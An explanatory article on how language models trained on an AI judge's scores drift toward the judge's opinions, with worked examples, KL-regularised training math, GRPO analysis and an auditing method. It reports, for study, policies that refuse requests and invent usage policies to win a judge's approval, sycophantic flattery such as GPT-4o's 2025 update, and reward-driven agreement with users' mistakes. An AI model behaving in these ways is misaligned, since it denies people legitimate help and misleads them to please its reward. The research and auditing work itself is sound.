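# How language models trained on an AI judge's scores come to echo the judge's opinions

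## How an AI judge trains a model, and what it means to echo the judge's opinions

Opinion echo is a shift in a language model's positions on contested questions toward those that another AI model scored higher during training. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and a chatbot composes its answers by drawing from those probabilities. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then turn it into an assistant in a stage called post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, some procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable.

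The model being trained is called the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The *judge* is the AI model whose scores or preferences supply the reward. A judge has an opinion on a contested question, in the sense used here, if it regularly scores answers on one side higher than equally good answers on the other. This pattern affects training in the same way whether or not the judge has anything like a belief.

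### A question without an answer key

Suppose a developer trains an assistant on the scores of a judge that mildly favours congestion charges, which are fees for driving into a city centre at busy hours. A city then asks the assistant whether to adopt one. If the city does, its engineers can count cars before and after, but they cannot count the cars that would have come in those same years without the charge. If the council votes it down, nobody can observe the effects it would have had. Evidence from other cities narrows the range of plausible effects, but it cannot settle whether less traffic is worth the cost to a night-shift cleaner who has to drive. The developer therefore has no later facts with which to correct the judge's score.

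In mathematics and programming, it is usually possible to check whether an answer is correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, separates rewards that a deterministic program computes (does the answer match, do the tests pass) from rewards that a learned model supplies, and recommends the first kind wherever a task allows it. Open-ended advice mostly doesn't allow it, and for such tasks developers increasingly write rubrics, which break the quality of an answer into explicit criteria. A language model assesses each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one reward. The drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that this method depends strongly on the quality of the assessing model.

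The lack of a checker also changes what counts as an error. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that when a reward is meant to track correctness, a systematic tilt in it is a fault in the specification. When the reward comes from preferences, a tilt reflects a statistical pattern in the preferences of the people or models that supplied them. A judge that favors congestion charges may therefore be working as it was trained to.

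### One training step

Before using a judge, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers written by people or other models. The result is the *starting model*. Reinforcement learning then repeats the steps that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes: the model writes several responses to a prompt, the responses are rated, and the model is updated to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

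Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an easy-to-follow version of this loop in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 9. The reward is the average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each, rather than the single digit the judge would print, so an answer can score 7.1. This makes the reward more sensitive to differences between answers, but it also means that a preference too slight to change the printed digit still affects the policy's reward.

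In an example of this procedure with invented scores, the prompt asks whether the city should introduce the congestion charge. Three of the eight answers support the charge, three oppose it and two are neutral. An answer's *stance* is the position it takes on a contested question, and it can be support, neutral or oppose. The supporting answers score 7.4, 7.1 and 6.8, the opposing answers 7.0, 6.7 and 6.4, and the neutral answers 6.9 and 6.5. In this example, each supporting answer has an opposing counterpart of the same quality that scores 0.4 lower. That 0.4 is the *stance gap* (Δ), the difference in the judge's average reward between answers that take one side and answers that take the other, with quality held equal.

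The algorithm in Liu and colleagues' experiments, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's mean (6.85) from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation (about 0.30). The supporting answers come out at +1.81, +0.82 and −0.16, and the opposing ones at +0.49, −0.49 and −1.48. An update then makes answers with positive numbers more probable and those with negative numbers less probable. Quality still matters somewhat, since the best argument against the charge becomes more probable and the weakest argument for it becomes slightly less so. On average, though, the supporting answers are 1.3 standard deviations above the opposing ones. This corresponds to a gap of only 0.4 points on a scale that runs to nine, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small gaps whenever the eight answers have similar scores.

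Every word of an answer receives the same number, so the update does not distinguish a recommendation from the tidy headings or correct sum that came with it. Whatever tends to accompany high scores becomes more frequent. One step changes little, but Liu and colleagues ran up to 1,200, drawing on a pool of about 117,000 instructions. A small constant push can compound over many steps, and under the standard training objective the odds in favour of the rewarded side grow roughly exponentially with the gap in reward between the two sides.

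### Judges, penalties and algorithms

Judges come in two main forms. A *reward model* is trained on comparisons between answers to output one number per answer. This training usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller prefers answer *y* to answer *y′* is σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*)), where *r* is the reward and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). If labellers pick the pro-charge answer six times in ten when quality is equal, the trained reward model has a stance gap of about 0.4 on this scale. A *prompted judge* is a general language model with written instructions, often a rubric. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the reward for a research plan is the share of rubric items it satisfies, less a penalty for breaking the format. A rubric item such as "reaches a sound recommendation" leaves a good deal of room for the judge's opinion, while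 "mentions the effect on bus times" leaves almost none.

Most accounts of the training objective include a brake. The policy should earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model, so the quantity to maximise is

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_start),

where *x* is the prompt, *y* an answer drawn from the policy π, and E the average over such answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model; it is zero when the two distributions agree. The weight τ is the *KL coefficient*, and a smaller τ means stronger optimisation. Notation varies: Liu and colleagues write β for this weight, whereas Shapira and colleagues write β for its inverse.

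In practice, the penalty is often turned off. Liu and colleagues set its weight to zero by default because it did not improve their results, and *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* reports disabling it to encourage exploration. Nothing in the objective then ties the policy to its original opinions, and only the number and size of the updates limit how far it moves. Those limits can keep the change small. In a fifty-step experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for scoring with rubrics, the divergence stayed below 0.003.

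Several algorithms optimise the objective or something close to it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes many small updates, clips them to limit how far any probability moves at once, and compares each reward with a forecast from a second network. GRPO keeps the clipping but replaces the forecast with the group's average reward, as in the worked example. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It uses pairs of answers in which a person or a model has marked one as better, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, with both measured against the starting model. Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The system draws N answers, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one, so a biased judge can alter what users read even without training.

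### From Constitutional AI to current practice

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and a reward model learns from their choices. The reward still comes from an AI model, but people supply the labels. The practice of replacing human labels with AI ones goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the company Anthropic that introduced the term reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

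In the first stage of their method, a model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers using written principles, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, this fine-tuned model produced pairs of answers to harmful prompts. The researchers gave each pair to a separate feedback model, along with one of sixteen principles drawn at random, and recorded the probability it assigned to choosing option A or option B. One principle was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The researchers then trained a preference model on 182,831 of these machine comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

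Bai and colleagues wanted to make supervision cheaper and its aims easier to inspect, since people can read ten or twenty sentences more easily than tens of thousands of labels. The written principles make those aims only partly clear, because the policy learns from the feedback model's interpretation of them, and the word "wise" doesn't settle whether a wise person would charge drivers. Recording the feedback model's probabilities instead of only its choices preserves even its slight preferences, as in the scheme with digits from 0 to 9.

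AI feedback has since become common. Much of the field turned for a while to rewards that a program can check and then, as *RubricHub* (2026) recounts, adopted rubrics to bring reinforcement learning back to open-ended tasks. Cost need not be an obstacle, since in the *Autorubric* experiment the judge scored all fifty steps for about $12. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists "model-based generative rewards" beside verifiable ones. A generative reward model writes its assessment as text, whereas older reward models only output a number. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, describes a generative reward model that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer.

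*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes replacing conventional reward models with rubrics and a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy itself serves as the judge, and training improves its judging and its answering together, with only a small set of human annotations. In *Training AI Co-Scientists*, the judge is a frozen copy of the starting model. If the judge and the policy share a leaning from the start, training would be more likely to strengthen it than to introduce a new one, and an auditor could easily mistake the result for the model's own character.

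Anthropic still combines human and machine judgment. When it published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the document to produce training data for later versions, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions paid workers who choose between answers, and notes that the grader in reinforcement learning may or may not be a language model. Public documents like these show that AI judges are regularly used for tasks without an answer key, but they reveal much less about what share of the reward on political questions comes from such judges.

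### Echo and its look-alikes

*Value drift* is any change in the distribution of a model's stances between two points in training. An *opinion echo* is value drift toward the stances a judge rewards, caused by training on that judge. For example, the starting model might be asked 100 times whether the city should adopt the congestion charge, with no hint of the asker's view, and support it in 40 answers. After training, it might support the charge in 70. A second copy of the starting model could then be trained on the same prompts, under a judge that is identical except that it lacks the tilt. If this copy still supports the charge in about 40 answers, the first judge's opinion accounts for the difference. A *paired-judge design* trains two copies of a model in this way, under judges that differ only in the opinion being tested.

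Suppose instead that the trained assistant advises against the charge when a shopkeeper writes that it will empty her street, and in favour of it when a cyclist writes that it is long overdue. This is *sycophancy*, agreement with the user's stated or implied view, so the assistant's position changes with the user. A severe case occurred in April 2025, when an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company began withdrawing the update three days after release. Most of its automated tests had looked good, but none of the tests it ran before deployment specifically measured sycophancy.

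The same judge can reward answers that agree with the user and answers that match its own opinion. To tell the two effects apart, an auditor has to ask the question neutrally, as a supporter, and as an opponent. If a supporter of the charge gets a supportive answer, either reward could be the cause.

A rising reward does not by itself show that any opinion has moved, because the policy may have learned something else the judge rewards, such as a style. If a judge gives higher marks to answers with numbered options and a warm closing sentence, the policy may adopt both while recommending the charge as often as before. Bai and colleagues saw something like this when they trained for too long: their models added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained under judges that reason before scoring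 learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then add a note assessing the refusal as appropriate. The judges scored these answers very highly. Style and opinion do overlap in one case, because a judge that rewards even-handed wording will push answers from support and oppose into neutral, which is also a stance.

The last change that can be mistaken for echoing is learning something true. Suppose the starting model calculates that a $5 charge on 40,000 vehicles a day raises $20,000 a day. The judge marks the error down, and the policy learns to write $200,000, which anyone can check without consulting the judge. The policy may then recommend the charge more often, because the charge now appears to raise ten times as much money. If the judge favors the charge, a simple count of stances would show a shift toward the judge's side. An auditor can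 test for this by giving the starting model the correct figure in the prompt. If its answers then move as far as the trained policy's did, the corrected arithmetic is enough to explain the shift.

### When the judge's opinion is the better supported one

These distinctions are harder to draw when the evidence favours the judge's side. If the best studies of comparable cities find large falls in traffic and few of the feared losses to shops, a judge that rewards sound use of evidence will score answers that support charges higher, even if it has no leaning toward charges themselves. The phrase "with quality held equal" also becomes hard to apply, because an auditor writing a matched pair of answers must either leave the best evidence out of the supporting one or accept that the opposing one is weaker.

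Separating the factual part of the question from the evaluative part removes some of the difficulty. Studies can estimate how far traffic will fall, but they can't settle how much that fall should weigh against the burden on people who have no alternative to driving. An auditor can therefore write two answers that report the same expected effects and differ only in how they weigh them. If the judge still gives a higher score to the answer that supports the policy, it is rewarding an opinion, however accurately it interprets the studies.

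When a judge is right about a question, echoing it gives the model the right answer to that question. Opinion echo is a claim about what caused a shift, and a paired-judge design can establish the cause without showing that the model's original position was better. But if the reward depended on the model's recommendation and not on its reasons, the same training with a judge that leaned the opposite way would have pushed the model in the other direction, and the model may keep its new position even when the facts change.

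Researchers can test this last point by having the judge score two answers, one supporting a charge and one opposing it, for a small town with little congestion and no bus service, where the case for a charge is weak. If the judge's scores depend on the evidence, the supporting answer should lose its advantage. If it keeps the advantage, the scores depend on the conclusion, and a model trained on them is likely to recommend the charge for the small town as well.

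## How a slight preference in the judge becomes a strong opinion in the policy

Even with no fault in the training, a judge that prefers the pro-charge answer in only 55 of 100 evenly matched comparisons can produce a policy that supports the congestion charge in 88 of 100 answers. The objective described above, average reward less τ times the KL divergence from the starting model, has an exact solution, so we can use the judge's stance gap and the KL coefficient to calculate where training would end if it ran to completion.

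### The policy that maximises the objective

Take a single prompt, and consider moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another. At the best policy no such move raises the objective, which means that *r*(*x*, *y*) − τ · log(π(*y* | *x*) / π_start(*y* | *x*)) has the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives

π\*(*y* | *x*) = π_start(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/τ) / Z(*x*),

where Z(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out this derivation in full. A shorter proof, in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), rewrites the objective for any policy π as τ · log Z(*x*) − τ · KL(π ‖ π\*). Only the second term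 depends on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only maximum.

Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Control theorists had derived it for control problems by 2007. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. DPO has the same optimum under its assumptions about preferences.

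To get from single answers to stances, add up the probabilities on each side. Suppose the judge's scores for supporting answers are spread just like its scores for opposing ones, only higher by Δ. Every supporting answer then gains an extra factor of exp(Δ/τ), and

odds of support after training = odds before × exp(Δ/τ).

The logarithm of the odds rises by Δ/τ. Differences in quality drop out of this calculation, because well-written answers gain equally on both sides.

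### From 55 in 100 to 88 in 100

If the judge picks the pro-charge answer in 55% of matched pairs, then under the Bradley-Terry model σ(Δ) = 0.55, so Δ = log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The judge's odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22 to 1, and the factor exp(Δ/τ) is 1.22 raised to the power 1/τ. At τ = 0.1, this means multiplying the policy's odds by 1.22 ten times, for a total factor of about 7.4.

| Pro-charge share before training | After, τ = 1 | After, τ = 0.1 | After, τ = 0.05 |
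|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 7% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% | 45% | 86% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 90% | 92% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

A policy that starts evenly split ends up exactly as one-sided as the judge at τ = 1, and more one-sided than the judge at lower τ. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) points out that the formula is a case of logarithmic opinion pooling, a statistical method for merging several experts' probabilities into one distribution. The starting model has weight 1 and the judge has weight 1/τ, so at τ = 0.1 the judge has ten times the starting model's weight.

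The effect of τ depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing τ by ten, so a value that keeps the policy close to the reference model with a Bradley-Terry reward model may let it move much further with a prompted judge that scores from 0 to 9.

An auditor can also work backwards from the change in the policy to the judge's preference. In the earlier example, support for the charge rose from 40 answers in 100 to 70. If all the other answers opposed it, the log-odds rose by 1.25, which at τ = 0.1 requires a stance gap of only 0.125. A judge would have a gap that size if it picked the supporting answer in 53% of matched pairs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same inversion to treat the difference between any two language models as an implied reward. It also identifies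 the base model as one source of such gaps, because reward models built on the Llama and Gemma model families leaned towards different values even when the preference data and training procedure were identical.

### Why a rare stance moves little

The log-odds rise by the same amount whatever the starting share, but the rise in the share itself depends on where it started. A small rise in the log-odds raises a share *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*) times that amount. This factor is 0.25 for an evenly divided policy and about 0.01 for one that takes the stance once in a hundred answers. In the table, a 0.1% share grows more than sevenfold at τ = 0.1 but stays below 1%. A stance with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, since no multiplier can change that.

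The same factor makes a stance that already dominates look stable. A rise from 90% to 98.5% seems modest, but it cuts the opposing share from 10% to 1.5%. An auditor who reports only changes in percentage points will find the largest movements on questions where the starting model was undecided, and may miss that a minority view has nearly disappeared elsewhere.

### A theorem for any behaviour

The calculation so far assumes that rewards on the two sides have the same spread. Shapira and colleagues dropped this assumption. Let *g* be any measurable feature of an answer, for instance 1 if the answer supports the charge and 0 if it does not. They prove that the average of *g* changes by

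Cov(*g*, exp(*r*/τ)) / Z,

where the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, is taken over answers from the starting model. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when the answers that show it tend to carry more of the exponential weight. For a yes-or-no behaviour with starting share *p*, the change equals *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)/Z, where *m*₁ is the average of exp(*r*/τ) among answers that show the behaviour and *m*₀ is the average among the rest.

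When optimisation is weak (large τ), the theorem reduces to comparing two averages. The behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it have a higher mean reward than answers that don't, and its share changes by about *p*(1 − *p*) times the gap in means, divided by τ. For an even split, a gap of 0.20 and τ = 1, this formula gives five percentage points, which matches the table.

The *mean-gap condition* uses the raw gap, measured on answers as the starting model writes them, whereas the stance gap holds quality equal. If the starting model argues better for the charge than against it, perhaps because it has read more advocacy than criticism, a judge with no opinion on the charge will still push the model towards support. An auditor therefore needs the raw gap to predict the shift, but needs the stance gap to attribute that shift to the judge's opinion.

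Under strong optimisation, the stance with the higher average reward can become less common. Suppose every supporting answer earns a reward of 1, while one in twenty opposing answers is excellent and earns 4, and the rest earn 0. Supporting answers have the higher mean, 1 against 0.2. Starting from an even split, support rises to 56% at τ = 2. With stronger optimisation it falls instead, to 42% at τ = 1 and 5% at τ = 0.5, because the exponential weighting increasingly favours the rare excellent answers. Shapira and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that the direction of the drift can reverse as training gets stronger, so a mean gap measured before training reliably predicts only the early direction.

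They also derive a version for best-of-N sampling. The average of *g* then changes by N · Cov(*g*, U^(N−1)), where U is an answer's reward quantile, the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. This formula is exact for the sampling procedure and doesn't assume that training has converged. It depends only on how the scores rank the answers. If the judge always scores supporting answers slightly above opposing ones and nothing else affects the scores, an evenly split model with N = 4 returns a supporting answer 94% of the time. When differences in quality affect the scores far more than this preference does, the highest-scoring answer is usually the best-written one, and the preference matters much less.

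### From choices to a reward gap

When a reward model learns from a judge's choices, only comparisons between a supporting and an opposing answer show how far the judge favours one side. Shapira and colleagues' *mixed-pair bias statistic* is the average, over these pairs, of the log-odds that the judge picks the supporting answer. If the choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the mean reward gap between the two answers that a reward model would learn from unlimited data. In the simplest case, the judge picks the supporting answer with a probability of 55% in every pair, and the average is 0.20.

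The odds usually vary between answers, so the overall win rate can wrongly predict which way the policy will move. Suppose nine in ten supporting answers win 60% of their comparisons, while the tenth contains an embarrassing mistake and wins 1%. Supporting answers win 54% of their comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are −0.09, because a reward model has to give the bad answers a very low score to fit their heavy losses. Weak training on that reward would move the policy slightly against the charge. An auditor should therefore average the log-odds as well as counting wins.

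Another problem is that the learned gap can have the opposite sign from the statistic when choices do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the statistic is 0.32 but the learned gap is −0.07. They also prove that the gap is positive whenever the statistic exceeds a threshold that grows with the reward model's average error on these mixed pairs.

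### The reward-tilt test

Shapira and colleagues tested the link between the judge's preference and the policy's drift on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and tentatively guesses that it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The proportion was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

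They then divided the prompts by the sign of this tilt and applied best-of-N sampling to a separate model. As N grew, the share of agreeing answers rose on prompts where the tilt favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction. After PPO training, that model also agreed with users' mistakes more often than before. The best-of-N result is stronger evidence, because the researchers varied the optimisation pressure themselves and the drift went in opposite directions on the two groups of prompts. They acknowledge that part of the measured tilt may reflect a preference for an encouraging tone, since they obtained the two sets of answers with different instructions, one to support the user and one to be accurate.

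These experiments concern agreement with the user. Their reward models learned from human comparisons, and their questions had right answers, so the figure of 30 to 40% is not an estimate of how often an AI judge favours one side of a political question. The theorem still applies, because it holds for any feature of an answer, including support for a congestion charge. The pattern across prompts differs, because a judge with its own opinion gives the same side higher scores whoever is asking.

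One of the researchers' conjectures, which they call self-agreement, is closer to opinion echo. Human raters may reward agreement partly because they share the user's belief and prefer answers that match their own view. The researchers also suggest that AI feedback could avoid inheriting raters' biases, but their theorem implies that any bias in the AI judge would be amplified in the same way. Their proposed correction to the reward could in principle target bias from human raters or from an AI judge.

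### How GRPO enlarges a small gap

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation enlarged the gap in the earlier worked example, and it can enlarge a gap much more. Suppose four of eight answers support the charge and score 0.51, while the other four oppose it and score 0.50. The mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the supporting answers get an advantage, or standardised score, of +1 and the opposing answers get −1. Scores of 1 and 0 would have given the same advantages, so a gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 1 when nothing else makes the scores vary. In groups of two, this happens whenever the scores differ, because the advantages depend only on which answer scored higher, as Vojnovic and Yun note.

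Scores usually vary for reasons other than the judge's preference. The difference between the two sides' average advantages is the score gap Δ divided by the standard deviation of the whole group's scores. If differences in quality give the scores a standard deviation of 0.30, a gap of 0.01 produces a difference in advantages of about 0.03 instead of 2. The preference is most likely to be the only source of variation when the answers are one-word recommendations, or when the judge gives nearly identical scores to all competent answers.

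*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) removed the division by the standard deviation while training on a Bradley-Terry reward model. The length-adjusted win rate on a benchmark of open-ended instructions rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the number of distinct answers per prompt rose slightly. The paper's explanation is that the division magnifies random noise when scores are close together. An opinion has a worse effect than noise of the same size because it pushes consistently in one direction and adds up across prompts, whereas noise largely cancels out.

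In a recommender-system experiment in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), the reward for a recommendation is the share of people who named the item. With 40 people, per-group scaling can magnify a small reward so much that an item named by one person gets the same advantage as an item named by all 40. The paper treats this as a worst case, and one of its models trained well with the scaling. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, omits this scaling, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies that omission as the change that alters the objective.

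Standardisation also changes where penalised training ends. Vojnovic and Yun solved for the policy at which GRPO settles on a question with two possible answers. If the judge always scores one answer higher and groups are large, that answer's final share is at least 1/(1 + τ²) and does not depend on the size of the gap. At τ = 0.1, an even split becomes 99.8% and a 10% share becomes 99%, where the exponential formula with a gap of 0.20 gave 88% and 45%. Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying τ by that standard deviation. As the policy becomes one-sided, its scores vary less, so the penalty weakens just when it is needed to limit further change. GRPO's usual estimate of the penalty also has a different gradient from the KL divergence in the objective above, which accounts for part of the difference from the exponential formula.

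Noise in the scores makes this effect much weaker. If the favoured answer outscores the other in only 55% of comparisons, Vojnovic and Yun's formula for groups of two at τ = 0.1 makes its final share the square root of its starting share. An even split becomes 71%, and a 10% share becomes 32%. Both are below what the exponential formula predicts for a judge with the same 55% preference. GRPO therefore does not always exaggerate the judge's preference, but it does when that preference is small and consistent.

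### Training without the penalty

Many developers set τ to zero, where the exponential formula has no finite value. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses this case for an idealised learner that chooses directly among outcomes. With two stances, the log-odds of the favoured side rise at a rate of 2*p*(1 − *p*)Δ. Any gap Δ, however small, moves the policy towards 100% for the favoured side, and the size of the gap affects only the speed. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, and the scores differ only by stance, the speed no longer depends on Δ.

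*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar result for training with an unreliable checker of right and wrong answers. Without a KL penalty, the share of wrong answers goes to zero if the checker is better than chance and to one if it is worse. With any positive KL coefficient, the share settles at a stable value between zero and one.

Sinha and colleagues also argue that one outcome can take over even when several are equally good. In their model, updates are proportional to an outcome's current probability, so the more common of the good outcomes gains faster. This requires some other outcome with a lower reward, because if every answer scored the same, all the advantages would be zero and the policy would not change on average. In practice, some answers are always worse. A policy that starts out supporting a position in 60% of its answers could therefore come to support it more often, even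 if the judge scores good answers on both sides equally.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, found a related effect when they rewarded a model for matching the distribution of human opinion on survey questions. With two samples per question, GRPO converged on the majority answer, and the model ended further from the human distribution than it was before training. This happened because of how GRPO handles rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, which an ordinary judge's scores do not. Given both results, an audit cannot treat the growth of a majority view during training as evidence by itself that the judge favoured that view. A paired-judge design would show how much of the growth the algorithm produces on its own.

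### How repeated rounds add up

Developers often train in several rounds, and some reset the reference after each one, so the penalty measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original model. Each round then multiplies the odds by exp(Δ/τ) again. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves that K such rounds give the same result as one round at τ/K. At τ = 0.1, the first round turns an even split into 88% and the second raises it to 98%.

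A large shift can go unnoticed when it builds up over several weak rounds of training. With the 55% judge and τ = 0.5, support rises from 50% to 60, 69, 77, 83 and 88% over five rounds. No round adds more than ten points, so an auditor who compares each version only with the one before it might accept every change. Comparing the last version with the first would show the full shift of 38 points.

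The equivalence is exact only if every round reaches its optimum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a schedule that kept the original reference and lowered the penalty coefficient to τ/2, τ/3 and so on. The two have the same optimum in theory, but the resets performed better. The paper's explanation is that, after each reset, the penalty kept the policy close to the good region the previous round had found.

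A preference in the reward can also pass from one model generation to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to use goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. A reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality scored outputs containing those words higher than other outputs for the same task in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, though, the words also became more common in samples without the Nerdy instructions, at nearly the same relative rate as in samples with them. OpenAI then found many examples containing the words in the supervised fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone identified the cause.

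The goblin case cannot test the exponential formula, because mentioning goblins is a verbal habit rather than an opinion and OpenAI does not report the size of the reward difference. It does show how a stance could compound. A reward favours a feature, the policy produces more of it, and the developer trains the next starting model on the policy's outputs. The feature is then already more common when the next round of reinforcement learning begins, even if nobody has deliberately reset the reference model.

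### Where real training departs from the formula

Most runs stop long before they reach the optimum. Moving one question from 50% to 88% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.33 on that question, measured over whole answers. If the divergence is only 0.003, an evenly split question can move by about four points at most. The fifty-step *Autorubric* run described earlier stayed below 0.003, so if its measurement covers whole answers, the policy could barely have moved toward the judge's opinions on a typical prompt. But training logs often report divergence per word fragment, and a tiny average per fragment can add up to a large shift over an answer of several hundred fragments. An average over prompts can also hide a large shift on a few of them.

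Exploration also limits how far the judge can shift the policy. The exponential formula reweights every answer the starting model could give, but the algorithm learns only from the answers it draws, so the judge cannot reward a stance that never comes up. In groups of eight answers, a stance that makes up 1% of answers appears in about 8% of groups, and one that makes up 0.1% appears in fewer than 1%. This restores some of the protection that Vojnovic and Yun's result for GRPO appeared to remove for rare stances, at least until a few lucky draws make the stance more common.

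A real network also cannot represent every possible distribution over answers, and this limitation tends to make the policy more one-sided. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when τ is small and the network cannot represent the ideal policy, training tends towards policies that concentrate on a few high-scoring outputs. If those outputs happen to share a stance, the policy will take it almost every time, even though the judge's opinion may have had little to do with the choice. The ideal policy can also be concentrated, since *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that weak regularisation commonly specifies a target with its probability concentrated in a small region. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates the two effects in theory, splitting the excess concentration into a part due to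 imperfect training and a part built into the objective. More data can shrink the first part but may leave the second unchanged.

Differences in answer quality can also weaken the effect of the judge's preference. In the exact solution, the log-odds rise by Δ/τ however much quality varies, as long as it varies in the same way on both sides. But in a short GRPO run, large differences in quality dominate the group's standard deviation, and most of the early change goes into better arguments, clearer structure or whatever else raises the score. Under strong optimisation, the single best answer matters most, and it may be on the side the judge slightly disfavours. A ceiling on the scale can also remove the gap, because a judge that gives every good answer 9 out of 9 can't score one side's good answers higher than the other's.

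The formula also treats each prompt separately, while a network uses the same parameters for all of them. A slant on congestion charges could therefore spread to parking fees and fuel taxes, as the goblins spread beyond the personality that earned the reward. Training on unrelated prompts could instead weaken the slant.

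## Finding out which opinions a judge rewards

To predict how training will shift a policy's opinions, an auditor needs to measure the judge's stance gap on each question. This requires only written answers and the judge's scores, so the auditor can do it before training starts. The auditor chooses contested questions, writes pairs of answers that differ only in stance, has the judge score them, and estimates the gap and its uncertainty. The auditor then asks the judge for its own view and checks whether that view predicts the scores.

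### Choosing the questions

A question suits this test if informed people disagree about it and no answer key exists. Records of how people answered can help identify such questions. For *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) drew on ten datasets whose topics include moral dilemmas, political controversies, matters of taste and unsolved scientific questions. Where a dataset recorded people's answers, they generally kept only questions on which neither side had more than 70% support. They concede that people can also disagree about whether a question is open. For example, one of their questions asks whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures.

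The auditor should add a few questions with known answers. If the judge does not score a memo with correct arithmetic clearly higher than the same memo with a wrong total, its scores are a poor measure of quality, and a stance gap near zero may only reflect noise.

### Writing memos that differ only in stance

Suppose the prompt asks whether the city should introduce a $5 congestion charge. The supporting memo reads:

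> The city should adopt the charge. It would cut traffic in the centre by about 15% and make buses faster. About 2,000 night-shift workers have no bus and would pay about $100 a month. The gain to bus passengers outweighs that cost.

The opposing memo reads:

> The city should reject the charge. It would cut traffic in the centre by about 15% and make buses faster, but some 2,000 night-shift workers have no bus and would pay about $100 a month. The cost to those workers outweighs the gain.

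Both memos have 46 words and give the same invented facts, so they differ only in how they weigh those facts and what they recommend. Both give the cost to the workers just before the verdict, which could favour the opposing side, so the auditor should put the workers first and the buses second in half of the pairs.

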